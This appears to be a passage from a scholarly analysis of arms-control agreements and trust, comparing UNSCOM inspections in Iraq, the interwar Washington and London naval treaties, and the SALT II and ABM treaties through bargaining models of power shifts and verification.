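After the Gulf War, Security Council Resolution 687 banned Iraq from possessing nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. A special commission, UNSCOM, was to verify the destruction of the missiles and the chemical and biological weapons, while the International Atomic Energy Agency dealt with the nuclear programme. According to the Arms Control Association, the resolution placed the burden of proof on Iraq and linked the lifting of sanctions to its disarmament.

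Saddam Hussein did not intend to disclose his weapons programs fully. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a chapter based largely on records that coalition forces captured in 2003, describes how he first ordered work on uranium centrifuges to resume, then had his weapons destroyed when threatened with renewed force. His son-in-law Hussein Kamil advised him to declare only what the UN already knew. Iraq therefore destroyed most of its undeclared weapons in secret, along with the records that could later have proved their destruction.

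The inspectors kept finding evidence of the old programmes. In September 1991 Iraqi officials tried to stop a team from leaving a site with documents on nuclear weapons work. Iraq tried to hide the purpose of one centrifuge laboratory by stripping the building, removing the topsoil and building an exact replica without traces of enriched uranium. It usually admitted something only when inspectors already had the evidence, a pattern American officials called "cheat and retreat". In November 1993 Iraq accepted long-term monitoring, hoping the Council would lift sanctions immediately, but it did not.

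In August 1995 Kamil fled to Jordan and told inspectors about biological warheads and a crash programme to build a nuclear bomb before the Gulf War. Iraqi officials quickly packed hidden documents into boxes, locked them in a henhouse on Kamil's chicken farm and hinted that inspectors should look there. The CIA's later review concluded that major concealment ended that year. But at the time, the disclosures convinced American analysts that Iraq was very skilled at deception. In Kydd's terms, Washington lowered its estimate of p just as Iraq became more honest, because Iraq's new admissions showed how much it had lied.

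### How inspection shifted power

UNSCOM responded by investigating how Iraq had hidden its weapons programmes, and asked for access to more military sites and to Saddam's palaces. The Special Security Organization, which had concealed the programmes, also protected Saddam. He lived in the palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work. Inspectors could not rule out hidden weapons at these sites without also learning about his personal security.

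At the time, the United States was helping Saddam's opponents try to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman report that the CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Better access for inspectors therefore improved a coup's chances. In the model, this raises Wo for the United States and lowers what the Iraqi government could expect from conflict. The inspections themselves caused this shift in power, whether or not either government's goals changed.

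Saddam and his officials understood the danger, and captured recordings show them discussing whether agreeing to the latest request would threaten the regime's security. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to palaces, security organization sites or similar places. A neutral inspectorate might have avoided the problem by reporting only whether Iraq was complying and keeping everything else confidential, but the CIA's presence made any such confidentiality impossible to believe.

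American intelligence was not good enough to replace the inspectors. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the Gulf War, and outsiders learned the full extent of its biological programme only because Kamil defected after a family dispute. Iraq still had experienced weapons scientists, so it could have rearmed fairly quickly. In the model's terms, λ and Wn were high and τc was low. Coe and Vaynman conclude that no deal was possible, because Iraq could too easily cheat on a deal without inspections, and sufficient inspections were too dangerous for Saddam.

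They reject the argument that no inspection could have proved that Iraq had stopped its weapons programs. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for the weapons, proved this at modest cost despite an insurgency. This shows that enough transparency was physically possible. But the search took place under occupation, after the government that feared such access had fallen.

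The theory explains the later confrontations better than the early ones. Coe and Vaynman say Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections to protect the regime, not because it had something to hide. But until 1995 Iraq was hiding a great deal, mostly about weapons that no longer existed.

### From the withdrawal to the war

By the late 1990s Saddam also saw little reward for taking the risk. He told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said Washington did not agree that sanctions should be lifted if Iraq complied with its weapons obligations. In October 1998 Congress passed the Iraq Liberation Act, which made the overthrow of Saddam's government official American policy.

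Iraq stopped cooperating in August 1998. In November, after the United States and Britain threatened to attack, it promised to resume cooperation, but then reversed itself again. UNSCOM withdrew its inspectors in December, shortly before American and British air strikes. A year later the Security Council created a successor, UNMOVIC. But Ritter (2000) wrote in *The Case for Iraq's Qualitative Disarmament* that efforts to resume inspections were still at an impasse in June 2000.

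Washington now had to rely on its own sources. Coe and Vaynman note that American intelligence analysts relied almost entirely on presumption when they judged, in 1997, 1999 and 2002, that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. The analysts thought Iraq was so good at concealment that they did not expect to find direct evidence, so finding none did not reassure them.

In a speech to the UN on 12 September 2002, President George W. Bush demanded that Iraq disarm and cooperate with inspectors. Iraq agreed to let them return, but according to the Heritage Foundation's *Disarming Iraq*, it insisted on respect for its sovereignty and said it would not obey any new resolution that changed its earlier agreements with the UN. *Disarming Iraq* argued that inspections under these conditions would fail from the start, because Iraq had used those agreements to restrict the inspectors. Inspections nevertheless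 resumed in November under a stricter resolution.

Iraq's cooperation in the last months before the war sometimes made matters worse. In his February 2003 speech to the UN, Secretary of State Colin Powell played an intercepted conversation in which one Iraqi commander told another to remove references to nerve agents, and presented it as proof of obstruction. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts* describes a later Pentagon study, which found that Powell and the intelligence agencies had misread the exchange, and that Saddam's record had led outsiders to mistake cooperation for deceit.

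### Was Saddam bluffing?

After the invasion, many people concluded that Saddam had been bluffing, and had wanted his enemies to think he still had the weapons. *Beware of Dog* uses transcripts of his FBI interrogations to argue that he was trying to deter Iran and other enemies. This explanation is appealing because it makes sense of his refusal to prove his innocence. But he gave these interviews in American custody, when he had good reason to present his conduct as strategy. The captured recordings are better evidence because they preserve what he told his advisers at the time. *Sanctions with Inspectors* finds no new support in them for the idea that he was bluffing. Coe and Vaynman go further, saying that ample evidence contradicts it.

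The recordings suggest that Saddam's advisers feared further admissions because they expected each disclosure to anger Washington and make it harder for sympathetic members of the Security Council, such as France and Russia, to defend Iraq. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes a government that could not escape sanctions by either confessing or denying, and whose officials did not reliably carry out its leaders' wishes. These officials behaved as if they had something to hide even after Saddam ordered full cooperation in August 1995, according to the Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma*, and outsiders understandably mistook the disorder for a deliberate plan.

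Saddam may also have misjudged how much Washington knew. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) suggests that he thought the United States must know he had no weapons. If so, he would have seen the demand for more inspections as a pretext, while American officials saw his resistance as evidence of guilt.

The captured records therefore support different explanations for different years. Until 1995, Iraq hid its past weapons programs mainly in the hope of ending sanctions sooner. From 1996, the danger that inspections posed to the regime mattered more, and so did Saddam's belief that sanctions would remain whatever he did. *Sanctions with Inspectors* puts most weight on that belief, while Coe and Vaynman emphasize the danger. The two reinforced each other, since Saddam had little reason to let his enemies inspect his home if he expected nothing in return.

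### Could a clean inspection have prevented the war?

Coe and Vaynman argue that, without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections, which would have satisfied the United States and prevented the war. This is the most doubtful part of their account, because it assumes that the United States wanted disarmament more than a change of government in Iraq.

Historians disagree about why the United States invaded Iraq. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb 2023) divides them into a security school, which thinks the Bush administration invaded mainly because it feared Iraq's weapons and links to terrorists, and a hegemony school, which thinks it wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. If the hegemony school is right, the decision to go to war did not depend on what inspectors found.

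Some evidence from the time supports the hegemony school. MERIP's *A Case for Concern, Not a Case for War* (2003) noted that no other member of the Security Council had made regime change its official policy. Testimony published as Brookings' *War Against Saddam's Regime Winnable but No Cakewalk* warned that Vice President Dick Cheney and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld seemed to doubt the strategy of giving inspections a last chance. A policy brief from the Washington Institute even treated a clean inspection result as a danger, because governments might then lose the will to keep monitoring Iraq. That worry had some basis, since Coe and Vaynman themselves accept the Iraq Survey Group's finding that Saddam planned to restart his programmes once sanctions ended.

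Domestic politics also limited what Washington could offer. Lee Feinstein, who directed policy planning at the State Department, recalled that a hostile Congress would have attacked the Clinton administration for drastically loosening sanctions. Rolf Ekéus, UNSCOM's first director, thought lifting them was politically untenable for American leaders.

American officials may also have had no aim beyond disarmament and still been impossible to persuade that Iraq had disarmed. A CIA review published by the National Security Archive criticized the agency's analysts for failing to see events as "a paranoid dictatorship" would. A government that expects perfect concealment will not believe an inspector who finds nothing. It is impossible to tell from the Iraqi records whether full access would have overcome that belief. Lifting sanctions might have persuaded Saddam to allow such access, but Washington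 had publicly ruled that out in 1997.

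## The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936

The naval treaties between the world wars worked for more than a decade without inspectors, whereas the agreement with Iraq failed despite having them. The United States, Britain and Japan limited their largest warships in 1922 and most of their smaller ones in 1930. Japan then gave notice that it would leave, although some of its own admirals doubted that it could keep up in a shipbuilding race.

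### What the treaties limited

*Peace and Disarmament* (Fanning, 1994) notes that naval spending took the largest share of Japan's budget after the First World War. Prime Minister Hara Kei also had a political motive for joining the Washington conference of 1921. Japan's constitution let military chiefs go directly to the emperor, and Hara hoped a naval agreement would strengthen the cabinet against them.

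The *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922), usually called the Washington treaty, required its signatories to abandon their building programmes for capital ships, the largest gun-armed warships, and allowed only replacements. The ceilings on total tonnage were 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons.

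This 5:5:3 ratio gave Japan 60 percent of American strength, but its naval planners wanted 70 and doubted that they could win a Pacific battle at 60. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Navy Minister Kato Tomosaburo therefore demanded a freeze on Pacific fortifications, because an American fleet without forward bases would arrive weaker. The Americans and British accepted a modified version of the freeze.

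The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers or submarines, so competition shifted to those ships. Pen and Sword's *Warships After London* describes how France and Japan in particular used them to make up for having fewer battleships. A conference in Geneva failed to agree on limits for these ships in 1927, but one in London succeeded in 1930. In the London treaty, formally the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, the three largest navies accepted limits on every main class of warship and agreed to start no new capital ships from 1931 to 1936.

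| Category | United States (tons) | British Empire (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan as share of US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships (1922) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 60% |
| Heavy cruisers, with guns over 6.1 inches (1930) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers (1930) | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers (1930) | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines (1930) | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
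| All 1930 categories | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 69.8% |

### Why nobody needed inspectors

Battleships took years to build, usually in open yards, so spies and newspapers could follow the work. Coe and Vaynman quote the British Admiralty's view that it would soon hear "from one source or another" if a rival started a battleship or a submarine. French and American officials largely agreed. Spies could not detect that a ship was slightly over the weight limit, but the Admiralty thought such violations marginal because a large excess would be noticeable. Slow construction also gave the other navies a long time to respond.

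The London treaty added a requirement that governments exchange data on most smaller warships. Within a month of laying down or completing one, a government had to report the date and the ship's displacement, main dimensions and largest gun.

Inspections would have faced the transparency–security trade-off. American officials feared that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines, and the Admiralty did not want foreigners to see how low its stocks of war material had fallen. The same governments reached no agreement on armies or air forces, because countries could quickly turn conscripts and civilian aircraft factories to military use, and spies could not tell how far a country had prepared to do so.

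Monitoring did not cause the later breakdown. Ambassador Saito told Washington why Japan was withdrawing in December 1934 in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*. He objected to the ratio system itself and asked for the abolition or strict limitation of "aggressive war vessels", but he did not accuse anyone of cheating.

### Japan's exit

Kato Tomosaburo, who had made the navy accept the 60 percent ratio, died in 1923. A Japan Society review of the historian Sadao Asada's work describes what followed as a struggle between the Navy Ministry, which wanted to honour the treaties, and the Naval General Staff, which wanted a larger fleet. Relations with Washington worsened in 1924, when an American immigration law excluded Japanese people. Yet Fanning finds that anger over the law did not end Japan's interest in naval limits.

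At the 1930 London conference, Japan's navy again asked for 70 percent, above all in heavy cruisers. The government settled for 60 percent in that class and about 70 percent overall. It also won an American agreement to complete the last three of the United States' eighteen heavy cruisers no earlier than 1936, 1937 and 1938.

Kato Hiroharu (also known as Kato Kanji), the chief of the Naval General Staff, seemed at one point to accept this compromise. According to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*, he then tried to persuade the emperor to block the treaty. His allies argued that the cabinet had violated the emperor's right of supreme command by signing it. Hara had hoped a naval agreement would strengthen civilian control, but the treaty's opponents used it to attack that control. The emperor approved the treaty on 1 October 1930, but the navy then pressed the cabinet for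 extra money to fix its "defects", according to *Katō's final years*.

In September 1931 the Japanese army began its conquest of Manchuria. *Return to great power competition*, a study of the Japanese navy's publicity, finds that the navy lost control of the public debate after the London conference and the Manchurian crisis, and tried to regain it from mid-1933 by campaigning in its own name. The Japanese government decided its policy on the treaties in September 1934 and gave formal notice on 29 December. Secretary of State Cordell Hull (1934) expressed regret in *Statement of the Secretary of State* but accepted that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty. Japan walked out of the next London conference on 15 January 1936, and the limits expired at the end of that year.

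### The balance of ships and money

When the Washington talks began, Japan had about 55 percent as many capital ships as the United States and 18 percent of American economic output, according to the encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*. The 60 percent ratio was therefore slightly better than Japan's existing position, and far better than it could expect from an unlimited naval race. American naval planners had hoped to hold Japan to 50 percent.

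By the early 1930s the two battle fleets were close to the agreed ratio. According to StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties*, the United States had two thirds more battleships, and its battleships could fire about 73 percent more shells by weight.

The United States had fallen behind in smaller ships. III Publishing's summary of Hull's memoirs reports that the American navy was below its treaty allowance when he took office in 1933. A year later the Senate voted 65 to 18 to build up to treaty strength within seven years. The plan described in TIME's *Foreign News* included 99,200 tons of destroyers and 35,530 tons of submarines, about two thirds of the American allowance in each class. Much of this would have replaced ageing ships, so the figures are a better guide to the navy's shortage of modern ships than to its total strength. TIME's *Toward Parity*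 reported in 1934 that the United States was building twice as much tonnage as Britain and six times as much as Japan.

Japan's actual position was thus better than the treaty ratio, but about to get worse. With fifteen American heavy cruisers in service, a Japanese force at its full allowance would have been 72 percent as large as the American one. Under the agreed timetable, that figure could fall to 68 percent in 1936, 64 in 1937 and 60 in 1938.

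### Did power drive Japan out?

This expected decline is the best evidence for a power shift. In Powell's model, a state that expects its position to worsen may act before that happens, and Japan gave notice in the same year as the new American programme. The conquest of Manchuria may also have led Japan to think it needed more strength, since it now had more to defend and more reason to expect American opposition.

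But if Japan left the treaties, the American programme would continue without treaty limits. In November 1934 Carl Vinson, who chaired the House Naval Affairs Committee, promised in the United Press Association's *America and Japan* to find money for five American ships for every three that Japan laid down. The end of the Washington treaty would also free the United States to fortify its Pacific bases. Japan had less than a fifth of America's output, so the limits worked in its favour.

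In June 1935 Admiral Kobayashi Seizo told the American naval attaché that Japan could not possibly compete with the United States in a building race. Ambassador Grew reported this in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* and described a split between cautious older admirals and a younger group that wanted parity or no treaty at all. He thought the younger group hoped that American pacifism or a reluctant Congress would hold back the American programme. If he was right, they were counting on the United States to build less than it could.

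Kobayashi belonged to the cautious group and was talking to a foreign officer six months after the notice. His remark is good evidence that the navy's leaders had heard the case against an arms race, but weaker evidence that the officers who won the argument believed it.

### Was the ratio a tool of containment?

Many Japanese suspected from the start that the Western powers meant to restrict Japan's policy in Asia. The American invitation of 1921 linked naval limits to a common understanding on the Far East. Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922* (1922) reports that Japan's militarist press called this "the greatest calamity that has ever overtaken the Japanese Empire". Hara's government still sent a delegation.

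The belief was at least twelve years old when Japan gave notice, and Japan had signed two treaties despite it. Japan's conquest of Manchuria probably spread the belief, since Washington condemned the conquest and then began to enlarge its fleet. This distrust differed from the kind in Kydd's model. Japan had little reason to fear that the United States would break the limits, because the American fleet had for years been smaller than they allowed. Japan distrusted Washington's reasons for wanting the limits, and monitoring could not have removed that distrust.

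Issue linkage explains little on the American side. The United States treated Japan's invasion of Manchuria mainly as a breach of a separate treaty on China, and kept offering Japan a new naval agreement.

### The victory of one faction

The domestic explanation fits the order of events best. The General Staff's campaign began in the 1920s, before the American programme and Manchuria, and grew into open revolt over the London treaty. By 1934 even its former opponents were carrying out its policy. The National Diet Library's *Diagram of the various factions* lists Admiral Okada Keisuke among the London treaty's supporters in 1930, and he was prime minister when Japan gave notice. Grew suspected that Navy Minister Osumi had backed the hardliners partly to keep order in the fleet.

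The Foreign Office spokesman Amau Eiji, quoted in TIME's *Words of Warning*, publicly claimed that no Japanese government could "last one day" if it compromised on ending the Washington treaty. He had an obvious interest in making Japan's position look immovable. But when Foreign Minister Hirota Koki was asked privately about Japan's conditions in September 1934, he replied that Japan had to end the treaties regardless of how far the other powers accepted its proposals.

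His answer also helps show whether new terms could have saved the agreement. President Franklin Roosevelt told his negotiators to offer a 20 percent cut in total tonnage, which would have left the ratios between the navies unchanged. Japan wanted a common ceiling for all three navies, and the Press Association's *Japan to Act* reported Saito's claim that Japan would scrap half its fleet to get one. Vinson had already ruled out parity, even if that meant losing the treaties. A government that wanted only a better ratio would have waited to see what it was offered, but if Hirota meant what he said, Japan would have given notice even if the United States had conceded everything.

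The treaties outlasted the quarrel of 1924 and the first three years of the Manchurian crisis. Their survival through the Manchurian years is weak evidence that they could withstand a loss of trust, because a government that had turned against the Washington treaty in 1931 could not lawfully have left it before the end of 1936.

Historians still disagree over whether Japan or the Western powers did more to bring down the treaty system, and over how the American naval revival contributed. Asada (1993), in *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty*, uses Japanese naval records to trace the conflict to the navy's hierarchy. Wright (2021) treats Japan's exit as part of the military's wider takeover of Japanese policy and the end of the cooperative diplomacy associated with Foreign Minister Shidehara Kijuro. These two accounts are compatible. Explanations that emphasise American rearmament are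 harder to reconcile with the dates, because the navy's anti-treaty faction had formed and chosen its target years earlier. The new American programme probably did help the faction win over the undecided.

### Why a fixed ratio was fragile

The faction's success was still partly due to the terms. The ratio expressed Japan's lower status in a single fixed number, and the navy had told the public that the right number was 70 percent. The fortification freeze and the delay in building American cruisers benefited Japan considerably, but they were much harder to explain.

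The three navies also had no way to adjust the ratio between themselves. Under the London treaty, a party that felt threatened by a country outside the three-power limits could build more, and the other two could then make proportionate increases, but no such procedure covered a threat from one of the three. A Japanese government that wanted better terms had to wait for the conference due in 1935 or give notice of termination. The Washington and London limits expired on the same day, which gave opponents a single date to focus their campaign on.

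The United States, Britain and France dropped the ratios when they signed a new treaty in March 1936. They kept limits on the size of ships and guns, agreed to exchange building plans, and allowed for Japan's absence. Battleship guns could not exceed 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 if any signatory of the Washington treaty had not accepted it by April 1937. Japan refused the 14-inch limit in March 1937, and in February 1938 it refused to reveal what it was building.

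## SALT II and the ABM Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union signed two nuclear agreements in the 1970s that are useful to compare because trust and power changed differently in each case. The second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT II) lost its remaining chance of ratification when Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, yet both governments largely kept to its limits until 1986. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty survived the hostility of the early 1980s, but in December 2001, when relations with Moscow were comparatively good, the United States gave notice that it would withdraw.

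### From SALT I to SALT II

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks began in late 1969, as the superpowers entered détente, a period of easier relations. In May 1972 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty, which limited defences against missiles, and an Interim Agreement, which froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. The two sides relied on national technical means to verify compliance with both agreements. *Jimmy Carter and SALT II* (Oyos, 1996) gives the frozen totals as 1,054 land-based and 656 submarine-based launchers for the United States, and 1,608 and 740 for the Soviet Union.

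Senator Henry Jackson condemned these numbers as grossly unbalanced and demanded equality in later agreements through an amendment that bears his name. The totals left out bombers, of which the Soviet Union had few. But the visible inequality became a political target, as the Japanese navy's 60 percent had.

At Vladivostok in 1974, President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed to limit each side to 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, of which 1,320 could carry multiple warheads. Jimmy Carter, who took office in January 1977, wanted much deeper cuts. That March his Secretary of State, Cyrus Vance, took two proposals to Moscow. One would have set a ceiling about ten percent below the Vladivostok level, and the other would have left each side with little more than the means to retaliate. Soviet leaders rejected both. Oyos attributes this partly to resentment that Carter had announced the proposals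 publicly and discarded years of careful negotiation. In WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jimmy Carter, 1987* (1987), Carter mainly blamed the quarrel over Soviet human rights.

Détente was already fading by then. During the war between Somalia and Ethiopia, Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko assured Carter that there was no Soviet military presence in Ethiopia. Carter knew from American intelligence that this was false but decided to keep negotiating. Moscow postponed a summit after Washington recognized the People's Republic of China in December 1978. When Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna in June 1979, each had recent reasons to distrust the other.

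SALT II set a ceiling of 2,400 launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 from 1 January 1981 (American Presidency Project, *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*). Bombers with long-range cruise missiles counted towards a separate, lower ceiling of 1,320. The Soviet delegation declared the size of Soviet forces on the day of signature (Federation of American Scientists, 1979).

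| Category | SALT II ceiling | Soviet forces, June 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400, then 2,250 | 2,504 |
| Launchers for missiles with multiple warheads, and bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 | 752 |

SALT II would have required the Soviet Union to give up 254 launchers or bombers, about a tenth of its total. It would also have let the Soviets add hundreds of launchers for missiles with multiple warheads, which worried the treaty's American critics more than the reductions reassured them.

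### Opposition before Afghanistan

The critics feared a "window of vulnerability", a period in which Soviet missiles could destroy most American land-based missiles in a surprise attack. An attacker aiming two warheads at each of the 1,054 American launchers would need 2,108 single-warhead missiles, more than the Interim Agreement allowed the Soviet Union on land. With ten warheads per missile, it would need only 211.

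The arithmetic overstates the danger, because American submarines would have survived such an attack and could have retaliated. Carter still took the problem seriously enough to approve a new missile, the MX, before he signed the treaty. He planned to move each MX among many silos, so that the Soviet Union would need almost two dozen warheads to be sure of destroying one. The treaty allowed each side one new type of missile, and Carter made sure the MX would qualify. This did not satisfy Jackson, who called the treaty appeasement as Carter was about to leave for Vienna.

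Many senators shared the concern about relative power. In December 1979, nineteen senators from both parties wrote to the president about the treaty's terms and the shift in the military balance. On 17 December, about a week before the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Carter (1979) replied in *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty Letter to 19 Members of the Senate* that he was confident of finding common ground.

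Some opponents had by then leaked a highly critical draft report by staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee. The press report *Senate SALT Debate Not Seen Likely to Begin This Year* noted that the draft had no official status and that the Senate would probably not take up the treaty before its December adjournment. According to Mohr (1980), in *Arms Pact Outlook Called Dim Anyway*, informal polls of uncommitted senators had indicated a serious possibility of defeat even before the crises in Iran and Afghanistan. Edward Rowny, a general who opposed the treaty, recalls in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Edward L. Rowny* that it had about 55 votes and had been "dead in the water" for months. Ratification needed 67 votes if every senator took part. Rowny had an interest in remembering it that way, but the polls suggest he was not far wrong.

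Distrust of Moscow was part of this opposition, but the treaty's supporters had allowed for it. The Senate Intelligence Committee expected, based on the record of SALT I, that the Soviet Union would exploit every ambiguity in SALT II and continue nearly all its existing concealment. The White House (1979) pointed out that the committee also thought the treaty would make Soviet forces easier to monitor, because Moscow could legally hide more without it.

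### Carter's change of mind

On 31 December 1979 Carter told ABC television, "My opinion of the Russians has changed most drastically in the last week", and added that it had changed more in that week than in the previous two and a half years. *My Opinion of the Russians Has Changed Most Drastically* (1980) called the remark strikingly naive. Its naivety makes it more believable as a report of what he thought, since a president seeking re-election gains little by admitting that he had misjudged his country's main opponent.

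Carter's advisers also saw the invasion as evidence about Soviet aims. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, told Ogden and Wierzynski in *The Afghanistan action* that it was a "watershed event" that marked a new stage in Soviet assertiveness. Carter cancelled contracts for 17 million tons of grain, restricted sales of advanced technology and hinted at a boycott of the Moscow Olympics. On 3 January 1980 he asked the Senate to delay its debate on SALT II.

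Carter's request to delay ratification does not seem to have come from a loss of belief in the treaty. In the statement announcing the delay, the White House (1980) said that Carter still believed ratification was in the interest of national security. Senator Gary Hart, a Democrat who supported SALT II, also thought that Carter had not lost confidence in the treaty's merits but feared that too many senators would now reject it. According to the State Department's historians, officials went on to discuss whether, how and when to seek ratification again.

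The trust threshold, p*, helps explain why Carter still wanted the treaty even though he thought much worse of the Soviet Union. The invasion lowered p, his estimate of the probability that Moscow was trustworthy, but satellites and the treaty's rules on concealment kept p* low enough that, in his judgement, p was still above it.

Carter later played down his change of mind, saying in the 1987 interview that his goals and philosophy had not changed. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a critic who became Reagan's ambassador to the United Nations, complained in an interview published by the National Security Archive that he had denied ever changing his mind about the Soviets. The two statements are compatible if he meant in 1987 only that he had never stopped wanting arms control.

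Issue linkage and domestic politics also played a part in the delay. Nobody claimed that Soviet troops in Afghanistan violated SALT II, and Carter had previously resisted making the treaty depend on Soviet conduct elsewhere. Howard Baker, the Republican leader in the Senate, said that the administration had now "embraced linkage in a lavish way". Ronald Reagan, then a presidential candidate, thought the crisis gave Carter a convenient way to avoid a defeat. By Carter's account, Baker had privately favoured the treaty but worried about Tennessee voters.

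Moscow made a similar choice. The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviets put Afghan success before SALT II and detente* reported in January 1980 that Soviet leaders considered their campaign in Afghanistan more important, for the moment, than the treaty's prospects in Washington. The invasion ended détente and any hope of early ratification, but SALT II might well have failed in the Senate anyway.

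### Limits without a treaty

The day after Carter's request, Southerland (1980) suggested in *Delay on SALT* that Carter might keep to the limits without ratification and hope that the Soviet Union would do the same. This is roughly what happened. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, Carter and then Reagan agreed to comply as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar statement.

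Reagan's compliance with SALT II is the best evidence that restraint did not depend on trust. He had campaigned against the treaty, promised to confront the Soviet Union and refused to seek ratification. Relations were so bad in his first term that the Soviet delegation walked out of separate talks on missiles in Europe. He still kept to the treaty's limits. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says both sides honoured them until 1986, a year after the treaty would have expired.

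The United States renounced its commitment in 1986, and on 28 November that year it exceeded the ceiling of 1,320 by deploying its 131st bomber equipped with long-range cruise missiles. By then Mikhail Gorbachev had led the Soviet Union for more than a year and relations were beginning to improve. If the limits had depended on trust, they should have failed several years earlier.

How much this proves depends on how demanding the limits were. The treaty required the first Soviet reductions only when it entered into force, so Moscow could keep its informal promise without giving up all its excess launchers and bombers. Both sides were mostly agreeing not to build more weapons, which is easier than dismantling them. Still, the limits did constrain Washington by the end. In 1986 it could not deploy as many cruise missile bombers as it wanted without breaking the ceiling or retiring other weapons.

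Reciprocity is the most likely reason that SALT II and the ABM Treaty survived. The American and Soviet governments could each watch the other's launchers and respond to a build-up with one of their own. Kydd's model leaves out this kind of punishment.

### The bargain behind the ABM Treaty

Missile defences can threaten the other side's ability to retaliate. A state with good defences could strike first and then shoot down the few missiles its enemy had left. Its rival would probably build more missiles to be sure of getting some through. The ABM Treaty left both sides open to retaliation, which made it safer to limit offensive missiles.

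The ABM Treaty at first allowed each side two defensive sites, later reduced to one with up to 100 interceptors. *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes how Washington came to accept such tight limits. Nixon's Defense Secretary, Melvin Laird, and his deputy, David Packard, expected American electronics to produce a much better system than any Soviet one, and in 1969 Laird proposed a dozen sites. Secretary of State William Rogers and Gerard Smith, who headed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted a ban because they thought defences would upset the balance with Moscow.

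Funding for the first phase passed the Senate that August only because Vice President Spiro Agnew broke a tie. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not pay for the whole system any time soon, and began to favour a strict treaty that would limit the Soviet Union to as few sites as Congress would fund. When Congress seemed more supportive, they asked instead for four American sites to every Soviet one, but Nixon decided that Moscow would accept only equality.

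Laird and Packard did secure other terms that mattered later. The treaty permitted some testing and did not forbid research on new technologies, although this made compliance harder to verify. It also let either side withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake, a clause that Smith's camp and the Soviet delegation considered unnecessary. Officials who wanted an American advantage saw the treaty as a way to hold back Soviet defences until the United States had better technology and a more willing Congress.

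The treaty then survived a collapse of trust and a violation. In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for a far more ambitious defence, and some of his officials argued that the treaty allowed tests of new kinds of components. The Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that the treaty prohibited. Washington protested, but neither side withdrew. The new American technology was not ready for deployment when Reagan left office, so leaving the treaty would have brought little immediate benefit.

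### The American withdrawal

The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 removed much of the reason for the bargain. Over the next decade North Korea, Iran and Iraq developed longer-range missiles, and Republicans in Congress called for a national defence against them by 2003. Even a small national system would have broken the ABM Treaty. President Bill Clinton agreed with Russia in 1997 on which defences against shorter-range missiles the treaty permitted, but the Senate never approved the agreement. He then proposed amending the treaty to allow a limited national defence, but Russia refused.

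On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice that the United States would withdraw from the ABM Treaty. His administration argued that the strategic setting had changed since 1972, because Soviet forces no longer threatened the United States and the greater danger came from missiles and weapons of mass destruction in other hands. The attacks of 11 September had made that argument more persuasive. Supporters of withdrawal also believed that defensive technology was mature enough for serious testing and deployment.

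The United States risked less by leaving the ABM Treaty because Russia, after a decade of economic and military decline, could not easily match an American build-up. The political scientists James Goldgeier and Michael McFaul wrote in 2003 that Bush could threaten to withdraw because Russia was too weak to do anything about it.

President Vladimir Putin called the US decision to withdraw from the ABM Treaty a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. In May 2002, a month before the withdrawal took effect, he and Bush signed the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty in Moscow. It committed each side to reduce its deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 and was due to run until the end of 2012. Russia also declared that it was no longer bound by START II, an earlier strategic arms treaty that had never come into force.

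The 2002 treaty contained no verification provisions and did not specify which warheads had to be removed or how. These vague terms suited a United States that wanted to keep its options open, and Russia had little bargaining power, so they need not reflect great trust. Russia had asked for a statement that American defences would not undermine its missiles, but Washington refused to include one. Putin's mild reaction is therefore poor evidence that Moscow had stopped caring about the ABM Treaty. Russia was still warning about missile defences when it signed New START in 2010.

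### Was it power or party?

The ABM case fits the general idea of a power shift, but not Powell's model, in which the declining state breaks the deal. In this case the stronger state left, because it now had less to lose from open competition. In terms of the trust threshold, the United States' payoff from defecting while Russia cooperated (T) had risen above its payoff from mutual cooperation (R), so Russian good faith no longer affected its choice.

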